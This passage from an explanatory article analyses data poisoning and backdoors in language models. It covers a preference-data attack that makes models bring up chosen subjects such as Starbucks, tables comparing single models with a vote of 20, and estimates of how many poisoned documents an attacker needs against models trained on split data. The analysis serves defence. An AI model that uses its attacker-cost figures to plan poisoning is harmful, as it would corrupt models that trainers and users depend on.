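This is a small study, with a single run and no comparison with averaging. The attacker's model also reached a surprisingly high accuracy of 84 per cent in the 60 per cent case. If the client had reversed 60 per cent of all its labels at random, wrong labels would have outnumbered correct ones in both classes, and by the majority argument its model should have got most of the traffic wrong. The high accuracy suggests that the client relabelled mainly attack traffic, or that the experiment differed from its description in some other way.

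### Voting among language models

A language model chooses one token at a time, so several models can vote on each token. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends certificates to this kind of voting. The paper calls its certificates conservative, so it also tests the vote against an actual attack on preference data.

The attack altered 10 per cent of the preference pairs to make the model bring up a chosen subject, such as Starbucks. The researchers compared one model trained on all the pairs with a vote among 20 models, each trained on a separate part of the data. The table shows attack success for OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token.

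| Subject | One model, temperature 0.25 | Vote of 20 | One model, temperature 0.8 | Vote of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 9.1% | 0.0% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| Trump | 35.7% | 1.5% | 47.0% | 1.9% |
| Starbucks | 24.3% | 1.6% | 37.1% | 3.0% |

These results are striking because every part presumably contained about 10 per cent poisoned pairs. Less overfitting to the poisoned pairs may explain some of the drop, since each model saw only a twentieth of them. The vote itself probably explains more, because the attack worked on a single model less than half the time and a majority vote suppresses any output that most models don't produce. If 20 models each had an independent 35.7 per cent chance of producing the attacker's token, at least 11 would produce it only about 6 per cent of the time. The vote would therefore help much less against a trigger that works on nearly every model, like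 the large square on ImageNet.

A whole answer is harder to guarantee than a single label. If an attacker changes one token, the models continue from different text, and every later token may change. A guarantee that a 200-token answer will stay exactly the same can therefore be no stronger than the guarantee for the token with the closest vote.

### What a near-constant requirement would mean for the attacker

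If planting a backdoor takes about 250 documents whatever the size of the dataset, splitting the data among several large language models that vote should multiply the attacker's work. The attacker would still need about 250 poisoned documents for each model, even though each model trains on less text. This is an inference, because none of these studies pretrained a set of large language models on separate data and tested how they voted.

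If a trainer splits the data among 25 models, an attacker who can't choose where documents go would need about 6,250 of them for roughly half the parts to receive at least 250. An attacker who could steer documents would need 250 in each of 13 parts, or 3,250. Voting would help because poisoning a model takes a roughly fixed number of documents, which is also why large models look easy to poison. If success depended on the percentage of poison instead, an attack that worked on a single model trained on all the data would also work on all 25, since a random split would leave about the same percentage in each part.

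Having to produce 6,250 documents might not stop an attacker who can publish pages automatically, but one who has to get each document past a moderator would struggle. That many documents would still be only about 0.004 per cent of the training tokens in the 13-billion-parameter experiment by Souly and colleagues. The certificate would also cover far fewer documents than an attack would need in practice, since 25 models can't guarantee an answer against more than 12.

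Voting would place a much greater burden on the trainer. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used for the 13-billion-parameter model among 25 models would give each about 10 billion, which at the same ratio of tokens to parameters suits a model with roughly half a billion parameters. Training all 25 would take only about a twenty-fifth of the original computation, because each is 25 times smaller and sees 25 times less text, but the models would be very weak. Training 25 full-sized models properly would take 25 times the original computation and 6.5 trillion tokens of separate text, and generating each word of an answer would then require running all 25.

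Splitting only the fine-tuning data takes far less compute, because the models can start from the same pretrained model and each needs relatively few examples. The vote then protects against poison in the fine-tuning data but not in the pretraining text. If the shared model already contains a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, all the fine-tuned models will contain it too and will give the attacker's answer.
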